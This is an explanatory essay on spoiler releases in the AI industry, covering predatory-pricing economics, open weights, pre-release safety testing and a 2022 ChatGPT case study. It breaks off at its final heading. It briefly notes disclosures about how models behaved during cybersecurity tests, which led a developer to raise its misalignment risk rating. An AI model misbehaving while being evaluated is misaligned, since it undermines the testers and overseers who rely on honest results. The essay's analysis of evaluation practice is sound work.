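# Spoiler Releases in the AI Industry and Their Effect on Safety Testing

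## What a spoiler release is and how to recognise one

In the AI industry, a spoiler release is a launch or giveaway that would not be worthwhile for the developer unless it weakened a rival. It may be a new model, a free plan for an existing one, or a set of open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, published for anyone to download, run and modify. Spoiler releases matter for safety because developers normally test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before the public gets it, and testing takes time. A launch aimed at a rival may have to happen by a particular day, which could leave testers with less time, or reach a great many people at once, which could make testers' mistakes more harmful. Whether either happens has to be checked case by case.

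Newspapers used the term "spoiler" before the AI industry did. When Robert Maxwell launched the *London Daily News* in February 1987, Associated Newspapers, which published the rival *Standard*, revived its long dormant *Evening News*. Associated cut the price to 10p and then, when Maxwell cut his price too, to 5p. It also persuaded many street vendors not to sell Maxwell's paper, as the media scholar Julian Petley recounts in *The Revolution That Wasn’t*. Maxwell closed his paper in July, and Associated then shut the *Evening News*. Someone who had worked a single shift there recalled in Press Gazette: "It was crap and, almost unbelievably, it was meant to be crap." Some readers bought it thinking it was Maxwell's paper, and never bought his paper again. Petley acknowledges that Maxwell's management was partly to blame for the damage. The case is still a very clear example of a spoiler,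 because Associated had no use for the *Evening News* once its rival had gone.

### Spoilers and their neighbours

Most aggressive launches are not spoilers. A company that releases a better or cheaper model and makes money on it is simply competing, even if a rival suffers badly. A low price alone doesn't prove much either, because sellers often discount new products, as supermarkets do with soap. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that two of Google's Gemini 4 models came out in late 2026 at an introductory discount, with the price due to double on December 1.

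Some launches lose money in order to build a customer base. The company expects the same users to pay later, through subscriptions or advertising, and the plan would still make sense if the rival did well too. A spoiler's losses come back only if the rival shrinks, raises less money or gives up. (Competition economists call the question of whether a move would pay without that harm the no-economic-sense test.)

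Spoiler releases are hardest to tell apart from defensive releases, which a company launches or moves forward to avoid losing users, attention or funding to a rival. The two look the same from outside because every user a company keeps is one its rival does not get. They differ in whether the company wants the users for itself or wants to keep them from its rival, and a single product can serve both motives. The *Independent* launched a Sunday edition in January 1990, four months after the new *Sunday Correspondent* appeared. Petley counts this as a spoiling operation. But the *Independent on Sunday* kept printing until 2016, long after the *Correspondent* closed in November 1990, so it evidently had some other reason to exist.

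Whether a release is labelled a spoiler matters less for safety than it may seem, because a company that rushes out a model to keep its own customers can cut testing as short as one that rushes to hurt a competitor.

### The three forms

A developer can time a launch against a rival's to take the attention the rival was counting on, or to reach customers before they commit to a product, which economists call preemption. Associated did this in 2006, when it launched the free newspaper *London Lite* five days before News International's *thelondonpaper*. When an AI developer fixes a launch date for this reason and training runs late, the obvious way to make up the time is to shorten testing.

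A free or below-cost plan competes on price. The developer pays for the computing power a hosted model uses to answer each question, so a free tier (access at no charge, usually with limits on use) is an ongoing expense. A rival that charges has to match it or lose users. The model behind the plan may be months old and thoroughly tested, in which case rushing out the plan doesn't harm testing. But more people will use the model, so more will find whatever the testers missed.

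Open weights go further because they give away something a rival is trying to sell, and anyone can build on them. The developer may still profit if it sells a complement, a product that becomes more valuable when another gets cheaper, as cloud computing does when models are free. But the developer cannot take the weights back, so a mistake that a company could patch overnight in a hosted model remains in the released copies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, notes that decisions to release open weights are often irreversible. Users can also retrain the model to strip out its safeguards, so testers need to try this before release.

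### From the end of training to release

Testing begins before training ends. A developer saves copies of the model as it trains, called snapshots or checkpoints, and can run quick automated tests on each. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, builds on this testing. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run light tests at trigger points they set themselves, such as a given amount of training compute, and carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

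The fuller internal tests come in several kinds. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from the early years of the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, describes four: automated question sets, agent tests in which a model gets tools and a long task, expert red teaming, and human uplift studies. In red teaming, specialists deliberately try to make the model misbehave or help with something harmful. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The institute could run automated tests in a few days, or a week or two including checking and reporting. Tests with more manual work took one to two weeks, and full red teaming, sometimes with uplift studies, took several weeks. It ran the slow tests only where quick ones had found something worrying, which saves time but can miss problems the quick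 tests don't detect.

External evaluators, such as the institute or the nonprofit METR, then repeat or extend this work from outside the company. Their findings depend on the access and time the company gives them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internals and the ability to retrain it on chosen data, and white-box access gives full access to the model. With three weeks or less, they write, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or re-run failed ones. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests.

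Meanwhile, the developer builds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and decides who can use it. Testers then attack the safeguards to see whether they work. The developer may release the model as more than one product. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, released one new model as both Claude Fable 5, which has added safeguards and is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted and is for a few trusted partners.

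The release decision comes last, and it need not be a plain yes or no. Anthropic described one such sequence in the April 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training worried the company, so it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely from February 24. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Outside groups, including governments, also tested it. Internal specialists wrote up their findings, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on what they meant for its risk assessment. Anthropic gave the model to a few partners for defensive work but did not release it generally. It said its own safety framework had not required this restraint.

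A developer can have much of this work done early. Testers can write their tests, run uplift studies and measure dangerous abilities on an earlier "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. They need the final version to learn whether the refusals and filters work together, and to check that the abilities have not grown since they last looked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the UK institute two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and that the newer one became the first model to solve both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) from start to finish. An evaluator who had seen only the older checkpoint would have reported on a weaker model. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer windows make this problem worse, since the model may change a good deal between the day evaluators get it and the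 day the public does.

So a developer can truthfully claim months of testing even if it tested the finished model for only a few days. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want every report to state the exact version tested, the safeguards active during testing, and how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release.

### The safety margin

The safety margin is the gap between the risk a model may pose, given what testing has shown, and the level of risk at which the developer should not release it. It has to cover what the tests could not settle. Under the Code (European Commission, 2025), the margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. More testing does not always widen the margin, because it may reveal an unsuspected danger and show that the margin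 was thinner than it looked.

The margin can also shrink even when test scores don't change. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

Testing time alone is a poor measure of how thoroughly a model was tested. Ten people with good automated tools may learn more in a week than two people in a month. The computing budget also matters. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Depth of access matters too, because an evaluator who can only ask the model questions cannot make up for that limit with more time.

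Somebody must also have the power to delay the launch. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admitted to finding oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Such a late discovery helps only if the launch can still be delayed, and external evaluators generally cannot delay it. British pre-deployment testing is voluntary, and the government had announced no mandatory scheme by August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Inside the companies, the power to delay rests on safety frameworks, their published rules on which test results require which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of twelve such policies. These conditions help, but how much depends on who decides whether the company has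 met them.

### Grades of evidence on motive

Whether a release is a spoiler depends on the company's intent, and companies rarely announce that they mean to hurt someone. The evidence in the cases that follow falls into four grades, listed from strongest to weakest.

1. Internal documents and sworn testimony. People wrote the documents for colleagues, usually before anyone had a reason to tidy up the story, and witnesses under oath risk a penalty for lying. Even so, an email shows what its author thought, and the author may not have made the decision.
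2. Anonymous insiders quoted by journalists. They may have been in the room. They may also have a grudge, and readers cannot judge which.
3. Claims in lawsuits. A complaint is one side's case, written to win. If it quotes a document, the document counts under the first grade and the lawyers' gloss on it stays here.
4. Inference from dates. A launches on Tuesday, B on Wednesday, and the observer supplies the rest.

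Executives' public statements fit none of these grades neatly. They deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest, which is not often.

Dates rank last because coincidences are common. Suppose three companies each make ten notable releases a year, on random days out of 250 working days. Any one release then has about an 8% chance of falling on the same day as a rival's, and about a one in three chance of falling within two working days of one. Across the three companies, roughly one same-day pair a year would happen by chance. The figure of ten is only an illustration, but the companies do release a great deal. The newsletter article *OpenAI vs. Anthropic vs. Google* counted more than 195 releases and updates from those three, including new products and features. Launches also cluster in practice. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes a flurry of releases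 that included Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) reported that the two companies launched models on the same day in February 2026. Rivalry may well cause some of this clustering, but we can't tell how much from the dates alone. They become far better evidence when someone can show that a company had picked one day and moved to another after learning of a rival's plans.

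GPT-5.2 also shows how one launch can have several motives. It came out in December 2025, shortly after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" over competition. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came out that week. By the company's account, selected customers had already had the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the declaration. If so, the code red did not prompt OpenAI to build the model, though it may still have moved the release date by days. Building a model, choosing its launch day, setting its price and publishing its weights are separate decisions, and a company can make one of them to spite a rival and the others for ordinary reasons.

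The damage a rival suffers is no better evidence of motive than dates are. In September 1993 Rupert Murdoch's *Times* cut its price from 45p to 30p, and later to 20p, at which point it lost an estimated 11p on every copy. The *Independent* never recovered financially, although Murdoch's main target, according to Petley, had been the *Telegraph*. The Office of Fair Trading declined to act, saying there was a fine line between aggressive pricing and predation.

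## Why a company would lose money to weaken a rival

Murdoch could recover what the *Times* lost on each discounted copy only later, if at all. In predatory pricing, a company sells below cost to drive out or discipline a rival, then recovers the loss through higher prices, which economists call recoupment. A company that never recoups has only given its customers lower prices at its own expense. Anyone who suspects a spoiler therefore has to explain where the later profit would come from, and for decades many economists thought there usually wouldn't be any.

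### McGee's objection

Their doubt owes much to an article about oil refining. *Predatory Price Cutting* (McGee, 1958) found little or no evidence for the usual story that John D. Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, won its monopoly by cutting prices below cost in one market after another until its competitors gave up. McGee checked the story against the record of the court case that ended in 1911, which runs to more than 13,500 pages, and found that Standard had mostly bought its competitors. The result surprised him, though he had taken up the study because Aaron Director, a professor at the University of Chicago, had predicted it by logic alone.

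Suppose a company with three quarters of a market cuts its price below cost. It has to serve the customers this attracts, because a low price that buyers can't get won't hurt its rivals. If its costs are the same as theirs, it loses about three times as much as all of them together. The rivals can shut their plants for a while and leave it with all the sales and losses. When it raises the price, they start up again, or somebody buys the idle plants and runs them. Buying the rivals would have been cheaper. Monopoly profits would begin at once, and the company could add the money it would have lost in the price war to its offer. Either way, the monopoly isn't worth having if new companies can enter the market easily.

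Later writers argued, as summarised in *Strategy, Predation, and Antitrust Analysis* (Salop, 1981), that an equally efficient rival can borrow to cover its losses, which are smaller than the predator's, until the predator gives in. A lender who understands the situation will lend, so a sensible predator will foresee this and never start.

The comparison with Standard Oil fits some AI giveaways better than others. A hosted free tier resembles Standard's cheap oil because the developer spends more on computing as it draws more users from rivals. With open weights, the people who download the model pay for the computing, so the developer can undercut a rival across a whole market without paying to serve the users. But it can't raise the price of those weights later, so it has to recoup its losses through another product. A refiner could also close during a price war and reopen two years later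 making the same oil, but an AI company that did this would have a two-year-old model that is hard to sell.

As McGee acknowledged, a company can buy a rival only where the law allows it. He also thought a competitor's skilled staff could be harder to reproduce than its plant. Established AI companies can acquire whole teams through hiring and licensing deals, as Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) observe in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*. In one such deal in 2024, Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection $650 million and hired most of its staff. These deals partly substitute for buying the rival, so a company that can make them has less need of a spoiler.

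Scholars still argue over Standard Oil. *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* (Leslie, 2012) reexamines the history, and *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (Dalton and Esposito, 2007) reexamines the trial record. Dalton and Esposito call the influence of McGee's article astonishing and say the US Supreme Court's position on predatory pricing appears to rest on it.

### Paying for a reputation

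The best-known reply appeared in two papers in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Both start from a puzzle set by the economist Reinhard Selten. Suppose a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local competitor decides whether to open. If it opens, the store can either fight, by cutting prices so low that both lose money, or share the market. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to scare off, so it will share. The competitor in the 19th town knows that a fight there wouldn't change what happens in the 20th, so it expects the store to share and opens. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights, even though it seems sensible to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

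*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that this changes if competitors suspect, even with a small probability, that the store gains from fighting. Even an ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because each fight keeps the suspicion alive and sharing once ends it. In the model, a competitor earns *b* (a number between 0 and 1) if it enters and the store shares, *b* minus 1 if it enters and the store fights, and nothing if it stays out. With *n* towns left, counting its own, a competitor stays out if the probability it assigns to the store gaining from fighting exceeds *b* to the power *n*. If *b* is one half and the initial suspicion is one in ten, competitors stay out until only three towns are left, so the store keeps 17 of its 20 towns without a fight. If the suspicion is one in a hundred, it keeps 14.

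Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, built McGee's objection into their model by assuming that an ordinary company always does better in any one market by sharing it. They found that predation could still be profitable if it led others to expect a better return elsewhere. The company need not recover its losses in the market where it fought, and the rival need not leave. They also found that as the initial suspicion becomes very small, predation becomes very rare, but the fear of it still keeps competitors out.

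A reputation is worth more the more often a company can use it, and AI developers compete in launch after launch. Kreps and Wilson get the same result with a single rival that has repeated chances to enter. But the big AI developers all have reputations to protect, so their situation is closer to the paper's second model, in which each side is unsure about the other. Each may then keep fighting in the hope that the other gives up first, even if both will almost certainly lose money in the short run. Neither paper deals with launch dates. If the reasoning extends to them, a company that wants to be known for answering every launch within days needs a model ready in that time, and its testers have to work to that schedule.

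The banker in Salop's summary also has to know why the borrower is losing money. *Predatory Pricing* (Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, 2000) describes a distinct strategy, financial market predation, that exploits investors' difficulty in knowing this. Investors can't easily tell whether a predator or bad management caused a young company's losses, so they make further funding depend on results. A predator can then deliberately worsen those results. AI developers that depend on investment look vulnerable to this strategy. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic must pay for training and infrastructure mainly from AI products or outside funding, whereas Google can draw on its search business. A launch that frightened a rival's investors might be worth its cost even if few users switched.

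### What American courts require

American law has stayed closer to McGee. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, a cigarette maker, accused Brown & Williamson of using below-cost rebates to pressure Liggett into raising the price of its generic cigarettes. The Court held that a plaintiff must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs and that the seller had a reasonable prospect of recouping the loss. (The Sherman Act, the main American law against monopoly, requires a "dangerous probability" of recoupment.) The later profits have to cover the whole loss, including the time value of the money.

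Liggett lost. The Court thought it very unlikely in general that a company could recoup its losses by getting a whole industry to raise prices. Brown & Williamson had only 11 to 12% of the market, so to recover each $1 it spent, it would have had to raise the industry's profits by about $9, with $8 going to competitors that had risked nothing. An AI company that spends money to weaken one of several strong rivals has the same problem, because the other rivals will take some of the customers.

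The Court knew that these requirements are hard to meet. Companies also cut prices when they compete honestly, and judges who mistake honest price cuts for predatory ones will discourage them. *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing* (Hemphill and Weiser, 2018) reports that such claims fell into disuse in the 25 years after the ruling. John Kirkwood, writing in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022), found that no plaintiff had won an injunction or treble damages in a generation. The absence of a judgment against an AI company is therefore very weak evidence that the industry has no spoilers.

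The Court said that even "pure malice" towards a competitor does not by itself break federal antitrust law, and that failed predatory pricing generally benefits consumers, who enjoy the low prices. That reasoning works for cigarette prices, but a failed campaign against an AI rival can still cut a model's safety testing short. Whether a company could recoup its losses therefore helps an observer judge why it released something, but not how the release affected testing.

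Recoupment must be used carefully, even as evidence of motive. Kaplow (2024) points out that innocent explanations of costly conduct must also show how the company expected to recover its losses, since companies seek profit whether or not they are preying on anyone. A sceptic who doubts that a giveaway could pay by weakening a rival therefore has to explain how else it was going to pay.

### Would it have paid anyway?

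*Predatory Product Innovation* (Ordover and Willig, 1981) proposes a definition of predation that covers more than pricing. A practice is predatory if it would be unprofitable without the rival's exit but is profitable with it. The same idea underlies the no-economic-sense test. In a statement to a US commission on antitrust law, Pate added that a court should judge the conduct on the information the company had at the time. For a spoiler release, it is enough that the rival retreats, even if it stays in business.

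Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gives a model away at a cost of $400 million a year for two years. It thinks there is an even chance that its rival will retreat. If the rival does, the company will earn an extra $600 million a year in years three to five. Whatever the rival does, the free model also increases sales of the company's cloud service, a complement to the model, adding $100 million a year in profit for five years. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents today, and a dollar the year after is worth about 83 cents. If each year's costs and earnings fall at the start of the year, their values in today's money are as follows.

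| Present value, $ millions | Cloud service earns $100m a year | Cloud service earns $200m a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the giveaway | −764 | −764 |
| Profit from the cloud service | +417 | +834 |
| Result if the rival stays | −347 | +70 |
| Expected profit from the rival's retreat | +678 | +678 |
| Expected total | about +330 | about +750 |

With the smaller cloud business, the plan is a spoiler because it makes money only because the rival may retreat. With the larger one, the plan makes money even if the rival stays, so it isn't a spoiler, although it harms the rival just as much. The plan stops being a spoiler once cloud profit passes about $183 million a year. An outsider estimating that profit from published accounts could easily misclassify the plan.

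The cloud service also makes the spoiler easier to justify inside the company. Its $100 million a year lowers the chance of a retreat needed for the giveaway to break even from 56% to 26%. But if other competitors picked up half of what the rival gave up, the company would expect to lose about $8 million, and the plan would no longer make sense.

Lawyers disagree about what to compare the giveaway with. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* (2008, withdrawn in 2009) distinguished several versions of the test. Suppose the company with the larger cloud business could make $150 million by selling the model normally, but only $70 million by giving it away if the rival stays. Under a profit-sacrifice test, the $80 million difference would count against the company. Under the simpler version of the no-economic-sense test, the giveaway passes because it makes some profit. The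 department rejected the profit-sacrifice test, partly because nearly every investment, such as a new factory, gives up money now to win customers later. It also opposed using the no-economic-sense test alone, since it is often hard to tell which part of a profit comes from harming rivals.

### Giving away a complement

The cloud service in the example illustrates a very common business strategy. In a 2002 essay, the software developer Joel Spolsky argued that smart companies try to turn their products' complements into cheap commodities. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people book hotel rooms there, so a hotel owner wants flights to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky argued that IBM spent money on free software because it was becoming a consulting business, and customers who pay less for software have more left for consultants.

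A company can give away a complement to its own product without wanting to hurt the companies that sell it. A hotel owner who gives away flights has nothing against airlines, but an airline that has to compete with free flights is in trouble either way. This is why open-weight releases, including Meta's, are so hard to classify.

The best-known case in software is Microsoft's free browser. Netscape launched Navigator in December 1994, and within four months three quarters of internet users had it, according to Chan and colleagues. In May 1995 Bill Gates told Microsoft that the internet was of the highest importance. Microsoft bundled Internet Explorer with Windows at no charge and restricted Netscape's distribution. Netscape needed browser income to pay for development, and its business collapsed. The US government later won an antitrust case against Microsoft.

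"Our business model works even if all Internet software is free," Gates said, adding that Microsoft was still selling operating systems. Taken alone, his statement matches Spolsky's argument, because a free browser makes a Windows computer more useful. But Microsoft also gave Internet Explorer away for Macintosh and Unix computers, where it sold no Windows, so it had to benefit in some other way. Netscape ran on many operating systems, and developers might have started writing programs for the browser that would work whether or not a computer had Windows. The historians Thomas Haigh and Paul Ceruzzi, whom Chan and colleagues quote, think Microsoft wanted to ensure that a commercial browser market never emerged. Microsoft may also have wanted websites to work best with its own browser on every operating system, which also depended on Netscape losing ground.

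Microsoft eventually lost its dominance in browsers, as McGee would have expected. Firefox arrived in 2004 and Chrome in 2008, and Chrome had overtaken Internet Explorer by about 2012. But Microsoft had never planned to recoup its losses by charging for browsers. It wanted to protect Windows, and for that it only needed to hold Netscape off for long enough.

The comparison with AI has limits. Another copy of a browser costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from a hosted model costs money, so Google would spend far more giving away a chatbot than Microsoft did giving away a browser. This difference mostly disappears with open weights. People in the 1990s generally used one browser, but about one in five AI users now uses several apps, so a company that wins a user may have to share that user with a rival. AI models also change much faster than browsers did, and the people who build them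 move between companies. Chan and colleagues think these differences make a winner-take-all outcome less likely, though they expect the cost of AI to leave the industry with only a few large providers. Netscape might have survived a free Internet Explorer if Microsoft had not also obstructed its distribution.

### Announcing a product early

A company can hurt a rival by announcing a product before releasing it. In 1986 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled a market in which buyers arrive over time and a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Buyers who don't know that an alternative is coming choose the existing product, which strengthens its position. If a company announces the alternative early, some buyers wait for it, and that may be enough to make the market switch. The switch can leave people worse off overall, because those who already bought the old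 product are left with one that new buyers no longer adopt.

Chatbot users can change products in a minute, so an announcement shouldn't make many of them wait. Companies that build a model into their own systems have more reason to wait, because changing later is expensive. Announcements also cost very little. Critics cited by the U.S. Department of Justice worried that the no-economic-sense test would miss some misleading conduct because the company sacrifices so little. For testers, an early announcement is better than an early release in one way, since the public doesn't have the model yet. But if the announcement includes a date, any delay will embarrass the company publicly.

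Judges are even less comfortable ruling on new products than on low prices, because a product can be a real improvement and still ruin a competitor. Ordover and Willig argued that some improvements are predatory, but *Debunking Predatory Innovation* dismissed their model as "flawed in theory and unworkable in practice."

### Formal models of openness

Two recent groups of researchers have modelled why a developer would open its model, and neither needed a spoiler to explain it. In Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, a developer chooses a level of openness ω between 0 (no release) and 1 (fully open), and a specialist firm then improves the model for a particular use. Openness makes the specialist's work cheaper and shifts the cost of running the model onto it. In return, the developer gives up some of its direct income for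 a gain in reputation. If δ is the developer's share of the income from a closed model and *c* the cost of running it, the specialist's best improvement is

ω/2 × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − *c*ω).

With δ at 0.5 and *c* at 0.1, the specialist adds about 0.06 units of performance when openness is 0.2, and 0.45 units when the model is fully open. A developer with a weak model may find that help worth having, but one with a strong model can sell it as it is and generally prefers to keep it closed.

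The result agrees with what Qiu and colleagues see in the market, where the best models tend to be closed and companies open their weaker ones. A spoiler theory predicts the same pattern, since a company that is behind has less to lose by driving down the price. But Qiu and colleagues include no competing developer in their model, so it can't represent an attempt to weaken a rival. When a company that is behind publishes its weights, an observer can't tell from that alone which explanation is right. The model also includes a cost of releasing openly that rises with performance and covers, among other things, managing safety risks, so a developer can reduce this cost by skimping on that work.

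*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does include a competitor. An established developer sets a fee and a level of openness for its model. A second company, the deployer, builds an application on the model and gets better at adapting the model as it uses it. In the next period, a new developer arrives with a competing model, and the deployer may switch. Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, but it also gives the deployer tools and knowledge it can reuse with the newcomer's model.

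The established developer's strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from experience. If the deployer learns little, the developer expects to lose it, so it opens its model fully and charges a high fee while it can, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. If the deployer learns more, the developer turns to Defend, keeping the high fee but restricting openness to make switching harder. If the deployer learns a great deal, the developer chooses Dominate, with a low fee and somewhat more openness, so that the deployer builds up experience it would lose by leaving. A law requiring full openness can backfire by making the deployer impossible to keep. The developer then returns to the high fee, and the deployer may do less with the model than before.

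In Xu and colleagues' model, the developer holds off its rival by charging a low fee, and sometimes by becoming less open. It chooses full openness when it has given up on keeping the customer. This is almost the reverse of the popular account, in which a company publishes its weights to hurt a competitor. The popular account may still be right in particular cases, because the model leaves out any cloud service or advertising business the developer might want to protect. It also holds the quality of the AI models fixed and allows only one deployer.

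### Why "below cost" is hard to establish for AI

An American plaintiff who accused an AI company of predatory pricing would first have to measure the company's costs. In *Brooke Group*, the two sides agreed to use average variable cost, meaning the costs that rise with output divided by the number of units sold, and the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether that was the right measure. Most lower courts use it or marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, as Koob noted in a paper for the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. Both are close to zero for open weights, because the developer has already paid for training and one more download costs it almost nothing. A price of zero is therefore barely below cost, if at all.

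Hosted models have real running costs, but there is still much room to argue over which costs count. A $20 subscription might use $12 of computing, while each subscriber's share of training and research comes to $15. The company would lose $7 per subscriber, yet its price would be well above average variable cost. A plaintiff might reply that a developer has to keep training new models to keep its subscribers, which makes training more like a running cost. Long before today's chatbots, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan noted that courts designed these rules for physical goods, and that the rules are hard to apply when most of a product's value is intellectual property.

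Companies have long sold new products cheaply because they expect their costs to fall as they gain experience. *The Learning Curve, Predation and Antitrust* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) studies how to tell this apart from predation. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2019) draws on that paper and on Ordover and Willig's work to build tests for markets that develop over time. An AI developer may also gain from experience, by learning from its users' questions and corrections how to improve its model. If an answer costs 2 cents and the developer learns 3 cents' worth from it, the developer gains by giving the answer away, even if it has no rivals. But a rival that loses the user also loses the chance to learn from that user. The same free answer can therefore improve one model and hold back another, and accountants have no standard way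 to price either effect.

Investor funding also makes it harder to tell whether a company is losing money to weaken a rival. Young AI developers ordinarily lose money because investors have agreed to pay for growth, so a loss doesn't stand out as it would in an industry where companies normally make profits. The free plans that AI companies later offered in India, for example, lost money in a business where losses were already normal. A large company can also hide a loss by covering it with profits from elsewhere. This is legal in itself, and Chan and colleagues note that consumers benefit from it.

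A plaintiff who proved the loss would still have to show probable recoupment, and experts disagree about how long market leaders keep their lead. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, lists digital leaders that fell quickly, such as Nokia and BlackBerry, and sees little basis for antitrust action in AI so far. If AI leaders fall as fast, a company that drove out a rival would have little time to recoup its loss. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, point to Google, which still dominated search in 2024 after Microsoft had spent billions on Bing, and argue that data and users help strong companies get stronger. Both views may be right for different products, since leadership in AI models could change hands every few months while search, cloud computing and office software stay with the same few owners. Those owners can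 earn back a spoiler's cost without leading in AI.

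## ChatGPT, November 2022

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it had about 300 staff and no search engine, cloud service or office software that could earn back the cost of a spoiler. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported, based on documents, that the company expected revenue of just under $30 million that year and a net loss of $544.5 million. Yet OpenAI made ChatGPT free, and Google soon treated the chatbot as an emergency. From these facts alone, a reader might well suspect a spoiler.

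### Thirteen days

*How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) gives the fullest early account of the decision to release ChatGPT. OpenAI had spent the year working towards GPT-4, a much stronger model than any it had released. By November it was nearly ready, and the company planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Then, in mid-November, an executive told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks, using an older model. The order confused some of them.

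Roose's anonymous sources gave two reasons for the change of plan. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought a quick release would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new model. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the order.

According to Kahn, a team at OpenAI had already started on the chatbot in early 2022, because conversation seemed a good way to train a language model on constant human feedback. The first testers were lukewarm because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the data. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the public release as almost a Hail Mary and admitted he hadn't known whether it would work. *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with the head of the product, adds that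 volunteers spent a couple of months on prototypes such as meeting bots, and that people kept trying to use each one for everything else.

The staff remember the timing differently. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT* refers to a "10-day sprint", and one speaker in a podcast from OpenAI (2025) recalled that "we hadn't started on the project" a few weeks before the launch. By then, OpenAI had probably trained the chatbot but not yet built the public product around it.

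### Feedback, rivals and the holidays

OpenAI's staff have consistently said they wanted feedback. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a free research preview to show the model's strengths and weaknesses, and offered up to $500 in credits as contest prizes for useful reports. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven much the same in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Until then OpenAI had mostly reached the public through developers who built apps on its models, so it heard from users second-hand, and any change to a model could break the apps. The explanation flatters the company, but OpenAI published it on launch day, before anyone could have tailored it to the product's success.

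Nobody seems to have expected that success. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI worried that the chatbot would fail, and Liam Fedus, who worked on it, said it "couldn't even do arithmetic". Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. A speaker on OpenAI's podcast recalled that the night before the launch, the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked ChatGPT ten hard questions and found about five of the answers acceptable. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quoted. A million people used it within five days.

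The executives' fear of rivals was reasonable. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had recently presented a chatbot called Sparrow. Anthropic was holding back its own chatbot, Claude. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* later reported that Altman pushed for the launch both to beat competitors and to see how people would use the chatbot.

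OpenAI had more ordinary reasons to hurry as well. The holidays were coming, and a speaker on OpenAI's podcast called them a "natural forcing function" for getting something out. The company was also raising money. Kahn remarked that a cynic might connect the fundraising with the launch date, but OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence.

### Was it a spoiler?

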